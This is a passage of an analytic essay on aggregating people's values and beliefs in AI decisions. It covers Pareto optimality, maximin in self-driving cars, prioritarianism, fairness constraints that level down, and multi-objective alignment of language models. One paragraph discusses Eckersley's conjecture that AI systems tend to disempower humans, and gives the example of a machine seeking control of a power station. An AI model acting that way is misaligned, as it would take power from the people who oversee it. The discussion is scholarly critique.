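Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, call this restrictive, since people who all want peace and prosperity still disagree about how to get them. The assumption is especially doubtful for an AI that acts on behalf of several parties, known as its principals. Critch showed that when the principals' beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal machine tends to favour whoever forecasts better, and an example from his work with Russell shows how this happens.

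Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each a utility of 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it's red and to Bob if it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this bet, so the even split isn't Pareto-optimal by their own expectations.

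A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because the colour doesn't affect anybody's utility. It gives Alice the cake, even if it is green, when she has more than two thirds of the weight. It gives Bob the cake, even if it is red, when she has less than a third, and it splits the cake when her weight is in between. Critch and Russell check the ties at exactly one third and two thirds, and find that one owner still expects at most 20.

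*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* derives the rule the robot needs. The robot must evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's initial weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has observed. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob.

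If Alice gave a second event a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, the ratio would become 81 to 1. The robot would then impose a loss of 80 on Bob for a gain of 1 to Alice. If Bob had instead given the second event 0.9 and Alice 0.1, their weights would be equal again. Bayes' rule uses the same arithmetic to revise beliefs, but here it changes how much the robot favours each person's interests. If the parties have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the robot maximises Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

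*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops the result further and uses a simple agent to examine how it behaves in practice. This research is meant to make sharing an AI system more attractive than racing to build rival ones. Critch does not claim that Pareto optimality is enough to achieve that. A policy that serves only one party can be Pareto-optimal, and some choices of weights leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal. The parties may also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do alone. The model also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

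### Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the cake bet produces a total utility of 30 and the even split produces 40. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because their beliefs about the cake contradict each other.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away the country's traditional way of life. The others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave their traditions intact. Mongin argues that a preference gives society a reason to act only through the reasons behind it, and here those reasons conflict. The agreement therefore counts neither for nor against the bridge.

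Gilboa and colleagues give another example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. To each, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0, so each prefers to fight if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. If both put their chances at 85%, each expects a payoff of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 and chooses to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their payoffs will total −4.

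Spurious agreement also creates a logical problem for a planner with one set of probabilities and one utility function. Mongin shows that, when people differ in both beliefs and values, respecting every unanimous strict preference forces the planner to copy one individual's probabilities or one individual's utilities. Under the strong Pareto principle, no consistent planner is possible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces such impossibility theorems to cases in which disagreements about values and about facts cancel each other out.

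Gilboa and colleagues avoid the problem by applying Pareto indifference only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that society's probabilities must be a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities. If the robot gives Alice's and Bob's beliefs equal weight, it puts the chance of a red cake at 50%. The bet is then worth 15 to each of them and the split 20, so the robot splits the cake.

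*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) instead proposes counting a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify all those preferences. The cake bet fails this test because it suits Alice only if the chance of red is above two thirds and Bob only if that chance is below one third. A trade of apples for pears between people with different tastes passes.

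Averaging beliefs can still go wrong when people have private information. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. Each reports whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball expects the other to be black, and says odd. If both say odd, an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both balls are white and the total is even, so the observer should reject a judgment on which both people agree. *Bayesian social aggregation* raises a similar objection to the restricted Pareto condition, which can commit society to preferences that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know.

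A machine could instead use its own forecasts for everyone, which would satisfy Harsanyi's assumption of shared probabilities. It would then refuse the cake bet that both its owners want, and owners who expect such refusals may prefer to build separate machines. That possibility is the best argument for honouring bets between owners, but the argument depends on the loser keeping the agreement, as Critch and Russell acknowledge. It also applies only to those who took part in the bargain. If two governments share an AI system that honours their bets and one of them forecasts badly, its citizens bear the loss, including those who never shared its forecast.

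## The case for giving priority to the worse off

Under a weighted sum, the only justification for one person's loss is that other people gain more. Many philosophers think this isn't enough when that person was already badly off. They would give priority to the worse off, so in the earlier example of four policies they would prefer R or P to Q despite the smaller total.

The philosopher Derek Leben has worked out how a machine could follow the strictest version of this view, maximin. He takes it from John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. Rawls argued that they would make the worst-off position as good as possible, since any of them might end up there. Experiments can test whether real people choose this way, but Leben also defends the rule by its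 results.

### A car that protects whoever is at most risk

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Leben applies maximin to collisions in which a self-driving car has to endanger somebody. A blog post, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians who stumble into the road. If the car brakes, it still hits the pedestrians, and each one's chance of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.05. If it swerves, it hits a wall, and the passenger's chance falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The algorithm has three steps:

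1. For each action, find the lowest survival probability that anyone would have: 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving.
2. Choose the action for which this number is highest, here braking.
3. If two actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If nothing is left to compare, choose at random.

The car brakes, and on average 1.2 of the five people survive. If it swerved, almost four would. The choice would be the same with 40 pedestrians, but it would reverse if the passenger's chance were 0.05 and the pedestrians' 0.01. The rule also favours people who take fewer precautions. A cyclist with a helmet is more likely to survive a collision, so a car that must hit one of two cyclists hits the one with the helmet. Leben accepted this in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, although he objected to calling it punishment. He also pointed out that cars constantly choose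 between more and less risky paths, even if such dilemmas are rare. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for ignoring the dilemmas.

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people has a 0.24 probability of surviving if the car brakes and 0.79 if it swerves. Harsanyi's argument for maximising the average therefore favours swerving. Leben replies in *Ethics for Robots* (2019) that people behind the veil shouldn't know how many people occupy each position, so they can't calculate these figures. If they knew that only one person in 50 was paralysed, they could gamble on not being that person. But the purpose of the veil was to remove conflicts of interest, and people with an equal chance of being anyone already have identical interests. Hiding how many people occupy each position therefore needs another defence,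 and Leben's is that maximin solves problems of cooperation better than its rivals.

### What cooperation requires

Leben thinks moral judgments evolved, biologically or culturally, because they help self-interested beings to cooperate, and he evaluates moral theories by how well they do this. A cooperation problem arises when people pursuing their own interests reach an outcome that they all like less than some alternative. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the payoffs for two players, Ethan and Sean, in three versions of the game: the standard one, one that Leben calls repugnant, and one with unequal players.

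| What the players do | Standard (Ethan, Sean) | Repugnant (Ethan, Sean) | Unequal (Ethan, Sean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Only Ethan defects | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Only Sean defects | 0, 3 | 0, 1000 | 3, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 1 |

In all three games, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect, although both would be better off cooperating. Leben holds that a moral theory must move the players from mutual defection to an outcome better for both. Pareto optimality alone would not guarantee this, because in the standard game the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other are also Pareto-optimal.

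Maximising the sum passes this test in the standard game but fails in the repugnant one, where Sean's 1,000 points outweigh everything else. Sean is similar to the utility monster, but in a two-person game. Maximin selects mutual cooperation in both games. Leben claims that leximin, which breaks maximin's ties by comparing the next worst off, produces cooperation in every such game.

The unequal game is a counterexample to maximin if the payoffs measure how well off the players are. Maximin then selects (3, 3), in which Sean exploits Ethan and Ethan gets less than the 5 he would get from mutual defection. Maximizing the sum selects mutual cooperation. Maximin also selects mutual cooperation if it is applied to gains and losses relative to mutual defection, because cooperation gives each player 1 more, while (3, 3) gives Ethan 2 less.

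Leben does recommend comparing changes, but for a different reason. In his example, one person has a health score of 90 and five others have 5 each. One policy would bring all six to 30. Another would raise the first person to 99 and the others to 10. The first policy has the better minimum, 30 against 10. But the worst change under the first policy is a loss of 60 points, while the worst under the second is a gain of 5, so Leben chooses the second. He holds that it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve the condition of others. This seems right if the first policy means taking organs from someone, but it protects what people already have rather than giving priority to those who have least. Leben limits the effect by counting only "primary goods" such as life, health, opportunity and essential resources, so taxing someone's surplus wealth does not count as a loss.

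### Keeling's objections

*Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), by the philosopher Geoff Keeling, criticises the algorithm partly on the basis of an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer some gamble between A and C to B, provided that the chance of C is small enough. Suppose that a patient will lose a leg unless an ambulance takes her to hospital, and that there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal crash on the way. Almost anyone would go, but a person who applied maximin to the possible outcomes would stay at home and lose the leg, however small the risk of a crash.

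Leben's thick veil answers part of this, since the axiom concerns known probabilities and the veil hides how many people occupy each position. But it doesn't hide the survival probabilities, which the algorithm needs. Keeling also notes that survival may be a primary good even if a probability of survival isn't. If so, Leben's parties are choosing between gambles on a primary good. Strict maximin about life would treat survival probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 alike, because death is the worst outcome in both cases. Leben's algorithm instead uses ordinary probabilities within each life and maximin between lives. That mixture makes sense if risks to oneself differ morally from risks to others, but someone behind the veil is supposed to treat every position as possibly their own, and so can't distinguish the two.

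Another objection is that the random choice in the third step can ignore the number of deaths. Suppose a car must hit either one person or five, and whoever it hits will die while the others survive. The lowest value is 0 for both actions. After setting aside the zeros, the algorithm finds a lowest value of 1 for both, sets those aside too, and chooses at random between one death and five. Keeling observes that leximin with complete information would save the five. It compares everyone's position in order, starting with the worst off, and the second-worst-off person lives if the car hits one person but dies if it hits five. Leben seems to have moved toward this view, since his book allows the number of people to matter when the losses on both sides are equal.

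Under Leben's maximin rule, the number of people harmed doesn't matter even when the losses are unequal. The philosopher Susan Anderson pointed out to Leben that his rule would break one leg of each of 50 pedestrians to save a passenger from breaking two. Leben told Carroll that he found this crazy but had to accept it. When Carroll suggested a compromise between the sum and maximin, Leben doubted that one could exist, because a third theory would have to determine when to use each.

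### Between the sum and the worst-off person

A single formula can do the job without switching between theories. Economists often use the social welfare function

W = Σ wᵢ^(1−e) / (1−e)

where wᵢ is the welfare of person i and e is a number, zero or higher, that sets the degree of priority. At e = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the logarithm of wᵢ replaces each term. A small gain for a person at level w then counts in proportion to 1/wᵉ. The table shows how much more such a gain counts at level 4 than at level 8, and which of the earlier policies P (5, 5, 5), Q (10, 7, 2) and R (8, 5, 4) has the highest score.

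| e | Value of a small gain at 4, relative to one at 8 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Q |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | Q |
| 1 | 2 | R |
| 2 | 4 | R |
| 3 | 8 | R |
| 4 | 16 | P |

At e = 0 the function is the plain sum, and at e = 1 it ranks outcomes as the Nash product does. As e rises, the highest-scoring outcome changes from Q to R at about 0.76 and from R to P at about 3.25. Above that second value, taking three points from Person 1 to give one to Person 3 raises the score. As e rises further, the ranking approaches leximin. More welfare for anyone always raises the score, so the highest-scoring feasible outcome is Pareto-optimal at every value of e.

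Functions with e above zero express prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. With these functions, the car in the broken-legs case spares the 50 pedestrians unless e is about 34 or higher, assuming that an uninjured person has a welfare of 10, a person with one broken leg 9, and a person with two 8. IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* describes software from the Technical University of Munich that weighs risks across thousands of possible manoeuvres. The software's five principles include both minimising risk and giving priority to whoever a collision might affect worst.

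The formula needs a better measure of welfare than maximin does. Adding 10 to everybody's level doesn't change who is worst off under each policy, so maximin still chooses P. But under the formula with e = 4, R becomes the best policy, because the differences are now smaller in proportion to the levels. To use the formula, a designer has to know what counts as zero welfare, as well as how large each gain is.

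Prioritarians also have trouble with risk, even when only one person is involved. Suppose that a patient can have a certain welfare of 4 or an even chance of 2 or 7, and that expected welfare correctly measures how good a gamble is for her. The gamble is better for her, with an expected welfare of 4.5. At e = 1, however, the certain option scores ln 4, or 1.39, and the gamble averages 1.32, so a prioritarian machine refuses the gamble on her behalf. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve objected in 2009 that this is a mistake, since nobody else has a competing interest. A prioritarian can instead apply the formula to each person's expected welfare, but then a coin flip that leaves one person with 10 and another with 0 ranks as equal to a certain 5 for both.

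### Levelling down

A different objection, which Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), is aimed at people who value equality itself. Suppose a machine could move the world from R (8, 5, 4) to (4, 4, 4), making Persons 1 and 2 worse off and nobody better off. Parfit pointed out that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must regard this as an improvement in one respect. Critics of this view think the move isn't an improvement in any respect, because it's good for nobody.

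Egalitarians don't have to recommend the move. If they score an outcome by its total welfare minus half the sum of the gaps between people, R gets 17 − 4 = 13 and (4, 4, 4) gets 12, so R ranks higher. But if they subtract the whole sum of the gaps, R gets only 9 and the machine levels down. The 2026 proposal to judge AI by its effect on flourishing includes an adjustable penalty for inequality, so its ranking also depends on how much weight the gaps get. In this example, the machine levels down if that weight is above five eighths.

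Prioritarians find nothing good in the move. They think Person 3's gains matter more because Person 3 is at level 4, however much others have. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. Maximin ranks R and (4, 4, 4) equally because the lowest level is 4 in both, which is one reason to prefer leximin.

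Larry Temkin defends the egalitarian view by attacking the assumption behind the objection, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He imagines a world where sinners fare better than saints. Many people think something is wrong with this world, even if correcting it would make the sinners worse off and help nobody. If justice can matter without benefiting anyone, perhaps equality can too. The argument doesn't prove that equality has such value, but it shows that common sense alone isn't enough to support the objection. Even if the objection is right, equality could still matter as a means, for example because a large gap in wealth gives some people power over others.

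### Fairness constraints that harm every group

Levelling down is a practical problem in machine learning, where "fairness" often means that a model treats two groups alike by some statistical measure. Suppose a bank approves 80% of qualified applicants from one group and 50% from another, and a rule limits the gap to ten percentage points. The bank could satisfy the rule by approving 80% and 70%, but also by approving 45% and 40%. If a model with the second pair of rates costs the bank less, the training procedure will select that model.

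Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied this effect in support vector machines, which classify people by drawing a boundary between them. They counted each favourable decision as a benefit to the person's group and asked what happens when a designer tightens a fairness constraint that already affects the result. They proved that some further tightening always leaves neither group better off, and in some cases leaves both worse off. They demonstrated the effect on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. Always preferring the "fairer" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle. The result depends on counting favourable decisions as benefits, which is doubtful when a bank lends to someone who can't repay.

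Hu and Chen also show how to find the priorities implicit in a model. Any set of decisions that minimises a model's errors also maximises some weighted sum of welfare, in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to what they would gain from a little more of the good. If an extra unit of credit would help Ann twice as much as Bob, but the model gives neither of them more, it gives Bob's welfare twice the weight of Ann's.

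*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) shows that a firm maximising profit under a fairness constraint can be at a Pareto-optimal point, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But the two objectives are profit and a welfare score implied by the constraint, and this score gives negative weights to members of the advantaged group. Harm to them therefore counts as a gain, so the definition of welfare itself rewards levelling down.

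Designers can avoid the problem by changing the order of the steps. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) first finds the Pareto frontier for the two groups, using the widest available class of policies, and only then selects the fairest policy on it. The paper applies this method to female and male students. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell propose a different remedy in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many fairness methods achieve equality by making groups worse off, and that researchers rarely report or justify this. They would require a minimum level of performance for every group instead of a maximum gap between groups. If a cancer test detects 90% of tumours in one group and 70% in another, a minimum of 80% forces the developer to improve detection in the second group. A limit on the gap could be met by missing more tumours in the first.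 Leben has since moved from cars to classifiers too, and his *AI Fairness* (2025) again starts from Rawls.

### Many small claims against one large one

A floor for each group doesn't settle how many small benefits could justify a serious harm to one person. T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

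No function in the family above yields his conclusion, except at the limit. If Jones's suffering counts for 1,000 and each viewer's disappointment for 0.01, more than 100,000 viewers outweigh him. Raising e increases that number, but a large enough audience still outweighs Jones. Leximin requires rescuing Jones, but it also requires breaking 50 people's legs to spare one person a slightly worse injury.

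Theories of limited aggregation try to avoid both results. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?*, proposes adding up only "relevant" claims, those strong enough compared with the strongest claim they compete against. The viewers' claims are far too weak, so their number doesn't matter. One broken leg is close enough in severity to two that the 50 pedestrians' claims are added up, and together they take priority.

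The difficulty is consistency. Suppose that a rescue system can save one of three groups, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim:

- A is one person who will die, a claim of 100.
- B is ten people who will each lose a leg, a claim of 30 each.
- C is a hundred people who will each lose a finger, a claim of 9 each.

B beats A by 300 to 100, and C beats B by 900 to 300. But harm to a finger is not relevant to a death, so A beats C. If the machine compares two groups at a time and discards the loser, the result depends on the order of comparison. Starting with A and B makes C win, starting with B and C makes A win, and starting with A and C makes B win.

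Comparing all three at once removes the dependence on order. The fingers are irrelevant because a death is at stake, and B beats A. But if the machine then learns that it cannot reach A, it switches from B to C, even though it wasn't going to save A anyway. Voorhoeve accepts this, since on his view the relevance of a claim depends on its competitors. Patrick Tomlin found a stranger case in 2017. Suppose that B and C are the only groups, so C wins, and that we add one dying person to each. The two deaths make the fingers irrelevant, even though they seem to cancel out, so B now wins by 400 to 100.

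These inconsistencies can end in a Pareto loss. Suppose the rescue system receives one alternative at a time and compares it only with its current plan, and each change of plan causes a delay that leaves everyone slightly worse off. It could switch from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, with a good reason for each step. It would then save the same person as under its original plan, but later, and all 111 people would be worse off. A system that stored its earlier plans could reject the last step, but it would then let one person die to save a hundred fingers, which limited aggregation was meant to rule out.

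## The case for keeping values separate and letting people choose the trade-off

A rescue system that limits aggregation can rank options in a circle because its designers expect it to pick a winner in every comparison. Some writers on AI would drop that expectation. They want a machine to keep conflicting values separate, identify the Pareto-optimal outcomes, and let people choose among them. When the machine has to act alone, they want it to allow for uncertainty about which outcome is best.

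In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Peter Vamplew, Richard Dazeley and colleagues argue that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for machines all involve several factors that can conflict, and that the usual design, which maximises the expected value of a single number, handles such conflicts badly. They propose giving the machine a separate score for each objective and having it choose between actions using a rule that need not be a weighted sum.

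In the earlier example with outcomes (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), no weighted sum selects (4, 4). Suppose the numbers are a delivery robot's scores for speed and safety on three routes. A rule that first requires a safety score of at least 4, and then takes the fastest remaining route, selects (4, 4).

If this design's rule ranks the routes consistently, some single score would produce the same ranking. The main advantage of separate scores is that people can see how much safety they would give up for a faster route, and can then change the rule.

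### From impossibility to uncertainty

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes the stronger claim that a machine taking high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes at all. He sets aside Arrow's theorem about voting, whose assumptions may not apply to AI, and relies on theorems from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. The simplest of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that no consistent ranking meets four conditions:

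- At least one equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- Making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- For any well-off group, there is a larger badly-off group such that giving everyone in both the same level, somewhere in between, would be at least as good.
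- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

The conditions conflict. Suppose that everyone in the population guaranteed by the first condition is at 100. The second condition implies that raising them to 101 and adding a vast number of people at 1 would be no worse. If enough people are added, the third implies that putting everyone at 2 would be at least as good, and the fourth implies that putting everyone at 3 would be better still. The last population is therefore better than the first. But the first condition implies that it is not better, because 3 is a very low level.

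Eckersley takes such cycles as evidence that some comparisons are uncertain, and he proves that a machine must treat at least two comparisons as uncertain to break a cycle of any length. The rescue system, for example, ranked ten legs above one life, a hundred fingers above ten legs, and one life above a hundred fingers. If it treated only the last comparison as uncertain, the other two would still imply that a hundred fingers rank above one life, which would settle the last comparison.

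The machine could instead assign a probability to each complete ranking. Every complete ranking violates at least one comparison in the cycle, so the comparisons' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one therefore has a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. For Arrhenius's four conditions, that probability is at least 25%.

The machine still has to act. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, and treating the uncertain options as equally good, but he concedes that none is ideal. In the rescue case, doing nothing would abandon all three groups. Treating unranked options as equally good can also go wrong. In the earlier example of four policies, the Pareto principle doesn't rank P (5, 5, 5) against Q (10, 7, 2), or Q against S (5, 4, 5). A machine that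 treated each pair as equally good could move from P to Q and then to S, which is worse than P for Person 2 and better for nobody.

Probabilities don't prevent this kind of drift by themselves. Suppose the rescue machine gives a one-third probability to each of three rankings: fingers, legs, life; legs, life, fingers; and life, fingers, legs. Each preference in the cycle then has a probability of two thirds, so if the machine compares two groups at a time and follows the more likely preference, it repeats the same cycle as before. Eckersley also describes a more cautious rule, under which the machine acts only if one option is more likely to be best than the next by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. When the machine considers all three groups together, each has a one-third chance of being best, so it asks for supervision, which works if somebody can answer in time.

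It is doubtful that his conclusion follows. The theorem shows that at least one condition must be given up, but a machine could still have a complete ranking that violates one of them. Some philosophers reject the first condition because they accept that a vast population of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build such a view into a machine while people disagree so much about it. That disagreement is a good reason for caution, but it isn't part of the theorem. The theorem also concerns choices that affect who will exist, so a bank choosing between present applicants can rank its options by total welfare without running into the cycle. Eckersley thinks similar conflicts are likely between other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but he doesn't prove it.

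He also conjectures that powerful machines with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, because other agents could get in the way, while machines with uncertain objectives would do so only if others probably threatened a wide range of objectives. But money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for a wide range of objectives. A machine unsure which of three objectives is right could want control of a power station because it would help with all three, and the people who now control the station would be an obstacle to each.

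### A dial between profit and welfare

Many decisions involve only two objectives and a fixed group of people, which makes the frontier easy to compute. In the set-up of *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, a decision-maker such as a lender predicts two numbers for each applicant: the profit from approving them and the change in welfare that approval would bring. The lender then approves everyone for whom

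(1 − α) × profit + α × welfare

is at least zero. The dial α runs from 0, where only profit counts, to 1, where only welfare does. Suppose there are four applicants. Nina would bring a profit of 3 and gain 1 in welfare. Owen would bring a profit of 1 but lose 4, because the repayments would ruin him. Priya would cost the lender 1 and gain 3, and Raj would cost it 3 and gain 2.

| Setting of α | Approved | Total profit | Total welfare |
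|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Nina, Owen | 4 | −3 |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | Nina | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.6 | Nina, Priya | 2 | 4 |
| Above 0.6 | Nina, Priya, Raj | −1 | 6 |

Of the 16 combinations of applicants the lender could approve, only these four are on the frontier between profit and welfare. Giving up the first unit of profit adds 4 units of welfare and giving up the second adds 3, but the last step gives up 3 units of profit for only 2 of welfare. The paper proves that returns diminish like this in general when the decision-maker can randomise.

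The paper also measures the trade-off between engagement and quality on 39,817 videos promoted by YouTube's recommendation algorithm. Engagement depends on the number of views, and quality depends on the predicted probability that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy with the most engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raises average quality by 1.1%. Near α = 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3% lowers engagement by 5.2%.

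These figures are perhaps the best argument for computing the frontier before choosing. Few people could say in advance how much engagement a unit of quality is worth, but many would accept the first trade and hesitate over the second. Giving the machine a fixed weight would have meant choosing before anyone knew how much of one value had to be given up for the other.

The estimated trade-offs are only as good as the predictions behind them. In another experiment, models predicted the profit from harvesting abalone, a kind of shellfish, and how sustainable each catch would be. With 33 training examples, changing the weight on sustainability still produced a useful trade-off. With 16, the sustainability predictions were so poor that giving them any weight made the harvest less sustainable. The researchers checked the YouTube frontier against 541 videos that people had labelled by hand, but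 those labels had also trained the model that predicted quality, so the check is probably too favourable.

Rosenfeld and Xu propose making this kind of design a general principle of machine learning, with welfare as a core criterion alongside optimisation, generalisation and expressivity (the range of patterns a model can represent). In their view, learning algorithms should offer planners a wide frontier of possible trade-offs and let them pursue whatever policy they choose. Fairness constraints let planners decide only what to equalise.

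Rosenfeld and Xu also point out that people react to the policy. If a lender announces that it gives weight to need, applicants have a reason to exaggerate theirs, and a frontier calculated from past applicants may no longer be available. They also reject the suggestion that engineers could improve predictions while others set policy, with the two combined only at the end. They point to research on fairness, which arose because social considerations had to be part of the learning objective itself. Researchers in that field have found that fairness constraints alone can't guarantee equity, for example when a model's effects accumulate over time. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that critics object to relying on a central planner. In the lending example, whoever sets α decides whether Owen gets a loan that would ruin him, so it matters a great deal whether the bank, a regulator or the borrowers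 set it.

### Combining people's value systems

When many people have a say, a designer can combine their values before the machine acts. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, do this with a single formula. Each person or country i gives a number Rᵢ, such as how strongly it prefers one value to another on a scale from 0 to 1, and may have a weight wᵢ. The consensus is the number R that makes

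(Σ wᵢ |Rᵢ − R|ᵖ)^(1/p)

as small as possible. The method is called ℓp-regression, and p determines how much large disagreements count. Suppose five people with equal weights give 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. At p = 1, the formula minimises total disagreement, and the consensus is the median, 0.2. At p = 2, it is the mean, 0.34. As p goes to infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, and the consensus is halfway between the two extremes, at 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first result utilitarian and the last egalitarian.

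They applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey, to illustrate it rather than to draw conclusions about Europe. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of people who considered religion important in their lives, which ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The survey also supplied each country's views on divorce and on adoption by homosexual couples. The table shows the consensus on the two values, and on adoption as judged from the standpoint of permissiveness, on a scale from −1 to 1.

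| Weights and p | Preference for religiosity | Judgment of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, p = 1 | 0.504 | −0.054 |
| Weights by population, p = 1 | 0.444 | 0.187 |
| Either, p = ∞ | 0.580 | −0.077 |

At p = 1, weighting countries by population changes the consensus from a slight preference for religiosity to a clear preference for permissiveness, and from disapproval of adoption to approval. At p = ∞, the weights drop out of the formula. The consensus of 0.58 is exactly halfway between Czechia and Georgia, so the other 32 countries have no influence on it.

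If every country wants the consensus to be as close as possible to its own position, any number from 0.22 to 0.94 is Pareto-optimal, since moving it either way takes it further from somebody. The choice of p selects one of these numbers. But the "egalitarian" end of the scale, p = ∞, gives priority to those with the most unusual opinions, who need not be badly off. It also rewards exaggeration. If Georgia reported 1 instead of 0.94, the consensus at p = ∞ would rise to 0.61, while at p = 1 with equal weights it wouldn't move.

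Somebody has to choose p. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose leaving this choice to the people whose values are being combined. Their method, HCVA, starts with people's preferences between utilitarian and egalitarian principles. It combines these preferences repeatedly, raising p from 1 in steps of 0.1 until the result hardly changes, and averages the results. It then uses the p whose result is closest to that average to combine everyone's values.

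This gave p = 2.5 on data from the 2016 European Social Survey. Trevorrow and Ajmeri compared the resulting consensus with four others by ranking them for each country by how close they were to its values. HCVA came first for ten of 23 countries and scored 76 points in a count that included lower rankings. The runner-up, which scored 70, did not use people's principles and set p = 2.2, which is equally far from the two extremes. However, the two methods produced almost the same consensus, and the typical country's values were further from HCVA's. When they replaced people's stated principles with eight invented sets, the runner-up won on seven of them.

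HCVA also depends partly on the designer's choices. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that the step size and the stopping point affect p. They inferred people's principles from whether those people agreed that differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. Someone could firmly agree and still think that the majority should prevail when people disagree about tradition.

### Language models with adjustable objectives

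Rosenfeld and Xu observe that developers usually train a language model to maximise a single score representing human preferences. Researchers have found several ways to cover a whole frontier of trade-offs instead. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model for each objective and then average the copies' parameters. Changing the proportions in the average moves the model along the frontier without further training.

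Newer methods need to train only one model. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025) puts the weights into the prompt during training, so a user can later ask for, say, 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness. On two benchmarks, the model's Pareto frontier lay beyond those of earlier methods. *PARM* (2025) leaves the language model unchanged and steers its output during generation with a separate reward model that takes the user's weights as input. It matched the requested weights better than earlier methods and used less computation, and a small reward model could steer a much larger language model.

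All these frontiers consist of scores from reward models, and training may fail to preserve even preferences that everyone shares. Users also may not be the right people to set every weight. They can sensibly choose between brevity and detail because they bear the consequences, but harmlessness often protects other people. A user who wants help stalking someone would set its weight to zero, and the resulting answer could still be Pareto-optimal for helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers would have to limit the weights users can choose, and would then be making part of the trade-off themselves.

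### How fast the frontier grows

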